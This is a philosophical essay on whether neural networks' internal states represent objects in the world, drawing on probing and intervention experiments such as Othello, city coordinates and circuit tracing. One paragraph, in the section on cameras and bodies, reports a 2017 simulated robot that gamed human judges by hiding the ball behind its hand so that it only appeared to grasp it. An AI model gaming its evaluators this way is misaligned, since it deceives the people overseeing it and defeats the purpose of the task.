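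Some differences in the world never affect any text. As long as nobody on Earth or Putnam's Twin Earth has done the chemistry, people on both planets may write exactly the same things about H₂O and XYZ. Training a model on writing from both planets would not teach it to distinguish the two liquids, and no prompt could make it do so. If Putnam is right, people on the two planets still refer to different liquids, so the distinctions a model needs to predict text do not determine what the words in that text refer to.

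Other signals can separate states that text leaves merged. If satellite images show which way a storm is coming from, a model that has to predict both forecasts and images can no longer merge west and south storms without predicting less accurately. As long as the old tasks remain, adding new ones can split groups of states but can't merge any that were already separate. Berke and colleagues found something similar when they added tasks to their simulations.

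### Differences too small to matter

A penalty can be greater than zero and still have almost no effect. If the context "Tomorrow we expect" accounts for one in a thousand of the model's predictions, and the storm makes no difference to the others, merging storm and no storm raises the average loss by only about 0.0003 bits.

To describe when such a difference is worth preserving, Dalla Riva adds a price for complexity, β, to the loss:

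J = L* + β H(X).

H(X) is the entropy of the code. In the example with two equally likely states, keeping them apart adds 1 bit to H(X), so a predictor that minimises J will separate them only if β is below 0.0003. With β at 0.001, it will merge them. If developers then add weather reports until the context accounts for one in ten predictions, the penalty for merging rises to about 0.028 bits, and the predictor will separate the states. Dalla Riva suggests that fine-tuning may restore distinctions in this way when they matter to users but have little effect on ordinary text. The formula for J is only a model of training, and whether training penalises complexity in this way is an open question.

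An experiment with program code illustrates how the training text determines what a model can tell apart. Lisp programs contain many brackets, which must be properly nested. Dalla Riva trained small models to predict Lisp code, without labels showing which programs were properly nested, and then measured how much better they predicted real code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. A model trained on code with all the brackets removed scored −0.002, which is effectively no difference. The score was 0.46 when a tenth of the training code kept its brackets, and 0.78 when all of it did.

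In another test, models trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish less well, and did worse still on the Voynich manuscript, which is in an undeciphered script. Separately trained models also disagreed more on the unfamiliar texts. These results fit the theory, since training text doesn't constrain predictions in contexts it never contains. But almost any theory would predict that models do worse on unfamiliar languages.

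### Preserving a difference and representing it

The theorem describes the best possible predictor, and it does not imply that training will find one. The models in the experiments were also very small, and Dalla Riva presents them as laboratory organisms rather than as evidence about commercial systems. More seriously for the question of aboutness, the "world states" in these tests were features of the text itself, such as the language of a passage or the nesting of its brackets, so the tests do not show a model distinguishing states of anything beyond its input.

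Even a model that did so might not represent those states. Dalla Riva defines a model's encoding by its behaviour. The model distinguishes two states of the world if it makes different predictions after reading texts that give evidence of each. By this test, a program with the single rule "after the word *clouds*, predict *rain*" would distinguish a cloudy day from a clear one. The definition does not refer to the model's activations, which Dalla Riva describes as possible ways of observing the encoding.

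The theorem is more useful when combined with a theory of content. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, for example, a penalty for failing to distinguish a storm from no storm can lead training to select a state because it carries information about storms. But the same penalty also favours a state that carries information about forecasts, and the theorem does not establish which kind of information training selected for.

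### Beliefs about a hidden state

In many processes, the state that produces the signals changes over time and nobody can observe it directly. The best predictor then has to track how probable each hidden state is. Together, these probabilities are called a belief state, although the term does not imply that the predictor believes anything.

Suppose that the weather on an island is either in a wet spell or a dry spell, and that each day there is a 90% chance that the spell continues. A diary records "rain" on 80% of days in a wet spell and on 20% of days in a dry one, and "sun" on the rest. A reader of the diary who knows this could proceed as follows:

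1. At the start, the two spells are equally likely. The first entry is "rain", which raises the probability of a wet spell to 0.8.
2. By the next day the spell may have changed, so the probability becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
3. The reader therefore expects "rain" with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 ≈ 0.64.
4. If the entry is "rain" again, the probability of a wet spell rises to about 0.92. If it is "sun", it falls to about 0.42.

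With two hidden states, every belief state is a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The belief state changes as signals come in, and for some processes the points it can reach form a fractal.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a search for such a pattern inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained the networks on tokens from artificial processes whose hidden states they knew, including Mess3, which has three hidden states. They recorded the activations in the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. They then looked for a projection of these vectors onto a plane that placed each one near the correct belief state. For Mess3, the projected activations closely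 reproduced the predicted fractal. Networks whose activations matched the pattern better also had a lower loss.

This result goes beyond Dalla Riva's theorem because it concerns the activations themselves and comes from trained networks. A belief state can also contain more information than predicting the next token requires. In some processes, two belief states make the next token equally likely to be "rain" but lead to different predictions for the token after that. Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2025), whose work Dalla Riva discusses, found another kind of geometry in a network that predicts text. Its activations followed a curve that tracked the number of characters so far in the line, which helped the network predict line breaks.

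Mess3's hidden states generate the tokens, so the activations track something about the source of the signal that can't be determined from any single token. But Mess3 is defined by a few lines of mathematics, and its hidden states are not objects in the world like dogs and storms. As with other structural matches, a network might also contain the pattern without using all of it.

It is also unclear what would count as an error in such a state. Suppose the diary has recorded "rain" twice but the island is in a dry spell. Given the diary, the best predictor should be in a state corresponding to a 92% probability of a wet spell, even though this is misleading about the weather. A state corresponding to 70% would be closer to the truth, but it would be wrong by the standard of prediction. The standard that training sets is therefore how well the state fits the evidence, and anyone who holds that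 the state represents the weather needs a further reason to count it as wrong when the evidence misleads.

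## What experiments inside neural networks show

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, change some of them and run the network again on the same input. This makes parts of the dispute over the dog pattern testable, as long as we first agree on what a test has to establish. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from philosophical theories of representation. A set of activations represents a property if:

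- **Information:** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** The network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** An activation can be wrong about the property for a particular input.

### How a probe works

To test the first criterion, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from a network's activations. For the dog pattern, they could proceed as follows:

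1. Collect passages and label each one according to whether it concerns a dog.
2. Run the network on each passage and record the activation vector at one layer.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from some of these vectors. The probe never receives the passages, and the network's own weights stay the same.
4. Test the probe on vectors from new passages.

Write Z for the label, h for the activation vector and L for the probe's expected loss in bits. Then

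I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

If half of the passages concern dogs, the entropy of the label, H(Z), is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the label. An unsuccessful probe shows much less, because the information may be there in a form that the probe can't read. The signals leaving the retina, for example, carry information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a simple readout could identify the object (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Use and usability*).

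A powerful probe has the opposite problem, because it may compute the property itself. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which use weighted sums of the activations. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check called a control task. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict these labels too. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising them. Suppose one probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, while another scores 93% and 60%. The second probe gives better evidence about the network, although it scores lower on the real labels. *Probes and Validity*, a set of notes on the method, uses the term "selectivity gap" for the difference between the two scores.

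Even a selective probe can find information that the network never uses. For example, the dog label might be easy to read from one half of a layer when later layers take their input only from the other half.

### Changing the activations

Harding proposes testing whether a network uses some information by removing it and checking whether the network's output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is continuing "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Researchers then change the activations so that probes can no longer detect whether the subject is singular. If the model now gives each verb 50%, it was probably using that information. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the change has affected something else, because the singular verb is still far more likely.

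The same activations usually carry information about many properties, so changing the information about one may also change the information about others. Harding requires that probes for the other properties make roughly the same predictions before and after the intervention. Since researchers can't check every property, they can focus on those that would provide a rival explanation. They can also compare the intervention with a random change of the same size. If researchers can't change the information about one property without changing the information about another, Harding thinks it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

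Her third criterion needs a different test, because measuring information does not reveal errors. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes. At first, this person reaches left for things on the right. Their internal states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but their brain interprets those states wrongly.

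Harding's test for error is to correct the activation and see whether the output improves. BERT might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, researchers would change the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping other information the same. If BERT then assigns a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

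"Improves" here means "improves at a task the researchers chose". According to *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, a language model that predicts the next token well is not misrepresenting anything by its own standard. Harding sets aside the question of what connects a model's states to the world. Her tests can show that a network uses a state as information about some property, but we still need a theory of content to determine whether the relevant standard of success concerns dogs or texts.

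### The Othello experiments

The best-known experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used networks that are small or old by current standards. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on Othello, a two-player game of placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, such as "E3, D3, C4", with no rules or description of the board.

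After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's top predicted move was illegal about 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. This version still predicted legal moves in those games, with an error rate of about 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, but slightly more complex ones achieved the 1.7% error rate that Goldstein and Levinstein cite. When they trained the complex probes on a network with random weights, the error rate was about 26%, so the lower rate depended on what the original network had learned in training.

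The researchers also edited the activations until the probes gave a different board, such as one with a disc changed from white to black. They did this for 1,000 positions, half of which no legal game could reach, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edits reduced the average number of errors from about 2.7 to 0.12 for the ordinary positions, and from about 2.6 to 0.06 for the impossible ones. No training game contained the impossible positions, so the network can't have memorized the correct predictions for them.

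In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes could recover the state of the board after all, with an accuracy of over 99% in the later layers. They had labelled the discs of the player about to move "mine" and the opponent's "yours", instead of using "black" and "white". They could also change the network's moves about as reliably as in the earlier experiment by adding vectors along the probes' directions.

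These experiments come close to meeting Harding's criteria. The activations carry information about the board, and the network uses it to choose moves. After an edit, the activations are wrong about the actual game, and the network makes mistakes that match. A closer test would be to take games where the network makes an illegal move without any editing and check whether correcting one square in its activations leads it to make a legal one.

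The Othello experiments rule out the view that the network's states are only about individual moves in its input. They do not show that the states are about an object beyond the input, because the list of moves completely determines the board position, and most of the training games never took place on a physical board. The position is both a pattern in the moves and the thing the moves are about, so the two remaining candidates for what the states represent are the same.

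### Places, dates and colours

Cities and historical figures exist independently of any text, so they provide a better test. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 language models the names of tens of thousands of places. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name. For places around the world, the probes on the largest model explained about 91% of the variation in these coordinates. Other probes recovered the dates of historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

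Gurnee and Tegmark checked how far the probes had memorised where particular countries were by leaving all the places in one country out of the training data, then testing the probes on those places. The probes did worse, but they still tended to put the missing places in roughly the right direction from the others. The researchers also found single neurons that responded to place or date. For a few works, fixing the value of one such neuron changed the year the model predicted.

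This result shows that the activations carry more than the spelling of a name, since the letters of "Lisbon" don't indicate where it is. But texts about nearby places share many words, so the probes may be detecting a pattern in language. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map. Llama 2 did not receive these counts as input, so it must have learned the geography during training, but it may have done so just by tracking such counts.

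Abdou and colleagues found a modest match between language models' activations for colour words and the colours themselves, which shows that the activations do more than identify which word occurred. But the researchers did not change any activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the models used the match. The match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones, and the researchers suggested that this was related to how people communicate about colour. If so, the difference is some evidence that the models were tracking how people talk about colours.

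### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A network can predict well without a coherent model of what it predicts. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, each with a start, a destination and a list of turns. The networks nearly always chose possible turns, and probes could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether the networks' choices were consistent with a single map. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same turns from there. A network trained on the shortest routes met this condition in only about one case in ten. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its choices, it contained streets that do not exist, including some that would have to pass over other streets. When they forced detours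 at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

A network trained on random routes did much better on all these tests. Random routes include places and turns that the shortest routes avoid, so an accurate map was more useful to the network. Similarly, Berke and colleagues' simulated perceivers tracked a quantity better when their tasks were more varied.

The taxi experiment shows that a probe can identify the current intersection from an internal state that isn't part of a usable map of the streets, so a successful probe is weaker evidence than it seems. The state might still represent that intersection, since a person can know where they are and be wrong about which streets connect to it.

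In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues applied a related test to physics. They trained a network on simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas they found looked nothing like this and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

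This is good evidence that the network had not found Newton's law, but weaker evidence that its states were not about planets. Johannes Kepler was certainly thinking about planets when he described their orbits, decades before Newton explained those orbits by a force.

### Results from large production models

Since 2025, researchers have been able to trace some of the steps a large commercial model takes to reach an answer. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe the method, called circuit tracing. Researchers replace parts of the model with simpler components trained to give the same outputs with far fewer active units. They can then follow how one active unit affects another, and change units in the original model to check the result.

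In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar experiment on the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated units related to Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". When they replaced those units with units related to California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using an intermediate step, not just connecting "Dallas" with "Austin". But the experiment doesn't show whether the Texas units are about the state or about what people write in connection with its name, because replacing them would have the same effect in either case.

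Some states in the same model are clearly about text. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, it activated units for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. When researchers suppressed that word, the model ended the line differently. The natural interpretation is that this state was about a word to be written, even if it also carried information about rabbits. The curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in 2025 is also about the text, since it tracks how many characters a line contains. If some of a model's states are about text, we can't assume that a state is about an object just because the corresponding word refers to one.

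Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers also disagree about how to divide a model into parts. Williams and colleagues describe a problem called feature splitting, in which the number of units researchers find depends on the settings of their tools, so a single unit for dogs might become several units for different breeds. Williams and colleagues doubt that one division has to be the right one, since different divisions may suit different purposes. Having several possible divisions makes it harder to say which state is supposed to represent dogs, but it makes little difference to whether the model distinguishes dogs from cats.

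In another experiment from 2025, Lindsey changed the object without changing the text, by adding a pattern for some concept to a model's activations, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The object of a correct report here is a state inside the model, and the researcher knows exactly when that state is present. According to Williams and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) showed that the results are evidence that models can detect a change, but not that they have direct access to which concept the researcher added.

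### Conditions for having a world model

Researchers often describe results like the Othello experiments by saying that a network has a "world model", but they mean different things by this. Li and colleagues propose a definition. Let w be the state of the world, and let α be the process that turns it into the network's input. Let f be the part of the network that turns this input into activations, and g a simple readout such as a linear probe. The network has a world model if there is a simple description φ of the world such that

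φ(w) = g(f(α(w))).

A robot vacuum cleaner's camera turns a room into an image, and its network turns the image into activations. If a linear probe can read the robot's approximate position on a floor plan from these activations, the network contains a model of that aspect of the room.

The definition is easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add further conditions:

- **Learned:** An equally simple readout could not get the same description directly from the input.
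- **Emergent:** An equally simple readout could not get it from the output, as it could if the network's task were to report the robot's position.
- **Causal:** The description determines some aspect of the output, so that changing it has predictable effects.

They also allow a model to be "local", meaning it works only for some inputs. They suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

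The first condition excludes some impressive-looking results. Suppose a system's state has n dimensions and we record one number at each moment. A theorem by Floris Takens implies that, for many such systems, 2n + 1 successive recordings are enough to reconstruct the shape of the system's behaviour. If a network trained on the recordings contains that shape, it may only have copied it from the input.

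Li and colleagues look inside the network because good behaviour is not enough to show that it has a model of the game. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table. Vafa and colleagues test outputs instead, which catches a failure that a probe can miss, so the two kinds of test are best used together. Studies of the Othello network, for example, found that it also relies on brittle rules of thumb, so its model of the board explains only part of its behaviour.

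The definition mentions the world, but a test of it may involve only text. Li and colleagues' main example is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found a single neuron in it that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made it write negative text. Li and colleagues describe the neuron as a model of the reviewer's state of mind, but the positive and negative labels came from people who had only read the reviews. If a reviewer was paid to praise a kettle they hated, the review would be labeled positive, and a neuron that matched the label would misrepresent the reviewer's opinion of the kettle.

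### Whether a cause in the middle is enough

The same dispute arises about brains. *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for the evidence neuroscientists use to show that a neural response represents a feature. For example, the response should be sensitive to the feature. The published version, *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026), also discusses whether the response is specific to the feature and how it affects later processing.

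John Krakauer and William Ramsey think this sets too low a standard. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise their argument, we can explain and predict just as much by calling the state a "causal mediator", meaning that the input changes the state and the state changes the output, as by calling it a representation. In *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, Krakauer and Ramsey accept that people have representations at higher levels of analysis but deny that anyone has produced compelling evidence for them in neural states. Krakauer also holds that most intelligent behaviour needs no representation, and that an arctic fox can survive without thinking about what ice is.

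Krakauer and Ramsey's objection applies to the Othello network. We could say that some activations vary with the colour of the disc on square D4, and that changing them changes the next move, without saying that the activations are about D4. A defender of representation can reply that the rules of Othello let us predict the effect of an edit to any square, even in positions that the researchers have never tried. But Krakauer and Ramsey could use the same rules to make those predictions, as long as they know which activations go with which squares.

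Describing a network's internal states as representations is useful if it helps explain why the network succeeds in some cases and fails in others. If a game-playing network represents the board, we can explain an illegal move as the result of a mistake about the board, and predict that correcting the mistake will correct the move. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, similarly think we should study representation in connection with generalisation and prediction. In their framework, researchers pair the steps of a simple algorithm with parts of the network, then check whether changing each part has the effect the algorithm predicts.

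Krakauer and Ramsey suggest that evidence of representation should depend on how higher-level computations use a state. For the dog pattern, researchers could check whether a single change to it affects answers about diet, barking and vets in coherent ways. If the change affects only the next word, it is probably enough to call the pattern a "causal mediator".

### Whether behaviour has to come first

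Friedman and Duede have a different objection, aimed mainly at claims that language models have beliefs. They think researchers who look for beliefs inside a model can't rule out the alternatives. One is acceptance, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose. A vet may treat every new dog at a shelter as contagious until the test results arrive, without believing that they all are. If only the practical stakes change, beliefs should stay the same, but acceptances may change. Finding a state that corresponds to "this dog is contagious" with a probe doesn't show whether the model believes this or only accepts it, so we have to see how the model behaves in different situations.

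Friedman and Duede propose studying language models much as scientists have studied weakly electric fish, which use electric fields to find their way in the dark and to communicate. Scientists discovered how the fish's brains filter signals from prey only after watching the fish hunt and working out which kind of signal to apply. For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the prompts, tools, training and earlier conversation.

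This is a good objection to many claims about belief, but a state can represent a dog as contagious whether the model believes this or only accepts it. Their objection about labels bears more directly on representation. They point out that the Othello results depended heavily on whether the labels were black and white or "mine" and "yours". But both sets of labels describe the same board. Players usually take turns, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and a linear probe cannot easily convert between the two sets. The change of labels showed how the network stored the position, and did not cast doubt on whether it stored it.

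The problem is more serious for probes meant to detect truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that such probes failed on sentences containing "not", so they were not detecting truth in general. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then used better data and larger models, and found directions in the activations that separated true statements from false ones across several datasets. By changing activations along these directions, they could make a model treat a false statement as true. But Friedman and Duede point out that labels such as "widely believed by experts" would fit most of the same statements. If so, the probe could be detecting expert belief instead of truth.

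### How to separate dogs from reports of dogs

The text normally determines a text-only model's activations, so a change in a dog can't change the model's states unless the text also changes. To test whether a state tracks the dog or the text, researchers need texts that state one conclusion but support another, and they need to know the facts from another source. None of the experiments on places, colours or truth was mainly designed to do this.

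The easiest way to know the facts is to simulate them. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Simulate a shelter with dogs and foxes, and generate reports by witnesses who often mistake foxes for dogs at dusk. Include other evidence, such as tracks and what each animal eats.
2. Train a model on these texts. Then train one copy further with a reward when the food it chooses suits the animal, and another with a reward when the witnesses approve of its choice.
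3. Label each test case with the animal's actual species and with what the witness called it, and train a probe for each label.
4. Change what one probe reads while keeping the other's reading the same. Measure which food the model chooses and what it expects the witness to write next.

Suppose a fox was at the fence and the witness wrote "dog". If the model has a state that tracks the species, changing that state from fox to dog should change the model's choice of food but not its prediction that the witness will write "dog" again. If the model tracks only the report, researchers should find no separate species state to change in this way.

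The cases where the reported species differs from the actual species matter most. If witnesses are right in 800 of 1,000 cases, a state that only copied their reports would identify the species correctly 80% of the time. A probe could therefore seem to detect dogs well when it only detects the word "dog". In the 200 cases where witnesses are wrong, the same state would always be wrong about the species.

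Even if the result is positive, a state that tracks the species also tracks a complicated property of the text, which is that the evidence in it points to a fox. Someone who defines content by information alone will say that the state represents this property instead. Comparing the two copies would help to test the teleosemantic view. If rewards that depend on the animals produce or preserve a state for the species, and rewards that depend on the witnesses do not, we have a reason to say that the state is there because of what it does in relation to animals.

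Researchers could try a rougher version without a simulation by training a model only on documents written before people corrected a widespread mistake. The documents would have to include both the mistaken claim and the observations that later refuted it. They could then check whether any state in the model follows the observations where they conflict with the claim, and whether the model uses that state when a task depends on the facts.

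## Whether people and machines stand in the same position towards objects

A text-only model is affected by dogs only through the people who write about them, which seems to leave it cut off from dogs. But dogs also affect people only indirectly, through light and nerve impulses. These are signs in Helmholtz's sense, meaning effects that need not resemble their causes. The parity argument uses this likeness to defend machines:

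1. A person's thoughts about dogs depend on nerve impulses, which are effects of dogs and need not resemble them.
2. A language model's internal states depend on tokens, which are often effects of dogs too, and need not resemble them.
3. If impulses can carry thought to dogs, so can tokens.
4. People do think about dogs.
5. So a language model's internal states can be about dogs.

The argument also applies to people. If a model cannot represent dogs because it receives only tokens, then people cannot think about dogs, because their brains receive only nerve impulses. Both versions depend on step 3, so anyone who doubts that machines can represent dogs but accepts that people think about them has to reject that step.

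Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two. Smoke that drifts into an empty jar is as much an effect of fire as smoke that reaches someone's nose, but nothing in the jar is about fire. The likeness between impulses and tokens supports only the weaker conclusion that we can't rule out a signal's carrying thought just because it is an effect that doesn't resemble its cause. A commenter on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière made this point by asking how the electrical potentials and chemicals in our skulls acquire meaning. The sceptic therefore needs some other difference between people and machines.

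### What carries over from the sense-data case

The argument from illusion begins with how something looks to someone, such as a straight stick that looks bent in water. If a machine has no experience, nothing looks any way to it, so the argument doesn't apply. A network might still classify the stick as bent, but this is only a misrepresentation, and nobody is tempted to conclude that the network is aware of a bent object. The argument from hallucination also requires experience, because it compares two experiences that feel the same. (When people say a chatbot "hallucinates", they mean that it states something false.) If a machine did have experiences, both arguments would apply to it, and so would the replies to them.

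The argument from the causal chain does not depend on experience, so it can also be made about a neural network. Philosophers have to imagine a drug that produces the brain state of someone seeing an apple, but an engineer can reproduce a network's input by copying an image file. Identical pixel values will normally produce the same activations, whether they came from a camera pointed at an apple or from a drawing program. People have drawn three conclusions from such cases, and the implications differ for each.

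The first conclusion is that the immediate object of awareness is inner. Later layers of a network take the activations of earlier layers as input, but that doesn't make those activations objects of awareness, just as the optic nerve isn't one for us. Text is a better candidate for an intermediary, though it is outside the machine. A language model can count the words in a report about a dog, correct its spelling or translate it, but people can't examine their own nerve impulses in this way. This suggests that step 3 compares the wrong things. Tokens are more like print on a page than nerve impulses, and the model is more like someone reading about a dog than someone looking at one, though readers also think about dogs.

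The second conclusion, that we know about objects only by inference, is more plausible for a text-only model given a report about a dog than for a person looking at the dog. If the model knows anything about the dog, its knowledge depends on how it interprets the report.

The third conclusion, that we can think only about what is inner, does not follow without a theory of meaning, either for people or for machines. A drawing program could have produced the same activations, but that does not show that the activations are about pixels.

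### Learning about the world from other people

One proposed difference is that a text model is in contact with the world through human writers. People also depend on what others tell them, but Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a language model's complete dependence on others is a substantial difference.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies us in believing what people tell us. David Hume thought we are justified because we have often found that reports match the facts. A text-only model has never compared a report with a fact, so on Hume's view it has no such justification. Thomas Reid thought that we trust people by nature and learn from experience when not to. C. A. J. Coady later objected to Hume that no individual has checked nearly enough reports to justify relying on them in this way. For example, most people know their date of birth only from other people and documents.

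A model can still compare reports. Suppose an animal is equally likely to be a dog or a fox, and two witnesses are each right 80% of the time. If they judge independently and both report a dog, the probability of a dog is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the second witness copied the first, the probability is still 80%. Someone who was at the fence may know whether the witnesses spoke to each other, whereas a model has to work it out from clues such as a shared spelling mistake. This makes knowledge harder for the model to gain, but its states could still be about things beyond the text, just as a false rumour about Paris is still about Paris.

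A second proposed difference is that a model can't act and then check what happened. This is true in pretraining, because the model's predictions don't affect which word comes next in the training text. A model with a search engine can choose what to read next, which is a little like turning one's head, although it still gets back only text. People also think about many things they can't affect, such as stars, but they can look at them again.

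Text also differs from light because writers choose words to mean something, while a dog reflects light without intending to inform anyone. This makes reference easier for the model, since the word "dog" already refers to dogs. But it makes the signal less dependable, because someone can write "dog" after mistaking a fox for one, or when there was no animal at all.

### Chalmers on thinking without senses

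Many sceptics would reduce these differences to the fact that people have senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out their argument that language models lack genuine thought because genuine thought requires senses and language models have none.

Chalmers mainly attacks the second premise. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a man created floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so they couldn't feel each other. He thought the man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or even mental imagery. It might be an AI system that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers finds this conceivable and argues that nothing we know about thinking rules it out. Some human concepts, such as *red*,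 draw on sensory representations, but the evidence suggests that mathematical concepts need not.

A pure thinker could suppose that something causes its thoughts, but it arguably could not think about Barack Obama or water, because it has no connection with either. Chalmers then imagines that the pure thinker has language. Once it has read that Obama comes from Hawaii and was president, it can think about him much as newspaper readers do, because other people's use of the name connects it with him. It still wouldn't fully grasp *red*, and would use the word like someone who had spent their life in a black-and-white room.

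This is good support for one part of the parity argument, since it suggests that language can supply the connection that the senses usually supply. But the being in the example could think before it received any text, so the example doesn't show that text could give something the ability to think. Chalmers does not claim that language models think. A critic may also say that a pure thinker seems conceivable only because Chalmers has stipulated that it thinks.

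### Hohwy and Clark on the predictive brain

On a predictive account of the brain, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its model of whatever is causing that input. Jakob Hohwy, who defends this account in *The Predictive Mind* (2013), thinks it shuts the mind behind its sensory boundary. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. The brain can test its hypotheses about the world only against its sensory input.
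2. It has no other access to the causes of that input with which to compare them.
3. So the brain has to infer everything beyond the boundary where input arrives.
4. So the mind is on the inner side of that boundary, secluded from the world.

Andy Clark accepts that the brain makes predictions but rejects the picture of a secluded mind. One of his examples is a baseball player catching a high ball. The player doesn't have to calculate where the ball will land, and can catch it by running so that its image keeps rising at a steady rate. The player adjusts the run according to what they see, which changes as they move. In Clark's view, prediction serves this kind of loop between perception and action, and the loop puts the player in touch with the ball.

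Clark's example does not refute Hohwy's claim about evidence, because a good enough simulator could produce the same visual input with no ball there. But Hohwy's claim doesn't imply that we think only about our input. The brain's hypotheses are about what causes the input, and a hypothesis about a ball can be false because it is about the ball rather than the image on the retina.

Hohwy's argument puts people and language models in a similar position, because pretraining also corrects a model's predictions only against its input, with tokens in place of sensory signals. On Clark's view they differ, because a model in pretraining does not act in ways that change its input.

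### What cameras and bodies add

A camera removes the writer from the causal chain, but the model still receives signals, in the form of pixel values. Chalmers questions how much the change from text to images matters. Someone could write out all the numbers in an image file and give them to a text-only model as text, and a powerful model might process them nearly as well as an image model would. It would be odd if this trivial difference decided whether a model had sensory representations. He considers three answers: neither kind of model has them, both can, or only the image model does, because images and text play different roles in it. He tentatively prefers the second.

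The source of the numbers matters more than their format. A fox affects a camera's pixel values directly, whatever a witness would have called it. Cameras also make errors, for instance in poor light, but these are not the witness's errors, so a system with both images and witness reports could sometimes detect the witness's mistakes.

For Coelho Mollo and Millière, an extra source is not enough without the right selection history. They also think a language model gains no new content by passing commands to a separate program that moves a robot. They single out vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. Developers train these models on a combination of images, language, the positions of the robot's parts and records of movements. This training preserves at least some internal states because they help the robot choose actions that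 have the right result.

This argument is strongest when training depends on the results of the robot's own attempts. If training only rewards copying recorded movements, the robot succeeds by matching the record, much as a language model does when it predicts text. Even rewarding results can go wrong. In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2017, people watching a simulated robot through a camera rewarded it for grasping a ball. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to grasp the ball. The reward depended on how the scene looked to the judges, as it does when judges rate a chatbot's answers. This trick would not work if the robot had to carry the ball somewhere.

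### Whether video models expect hidden objects to persist

Someone who watches a ball roll behind a screen expects it to still be there. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies reporting that infants represent hidden objects by three and a half months. A hidden ball sends no light to the viewer, so a system that tracks it must do more than register what is in view.

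Researchers test video models with a method from infant psychology. They show a model two nearly identical videos, one of which contains an impossible event, and treat its prediction error as a measure of surprise. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a model from Meta that learns by predicting its own activations for missing parts of videos. On a benchmark called IntPhys, its prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. On the pairs that test whether objects continue to exist when hidden, smaller versions averaged 86%, compared with 51% for untrained networks. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) reports that the later V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5% on a harder benchmark with more realistic scenes, where guessing would give 50% and people scored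 96%.

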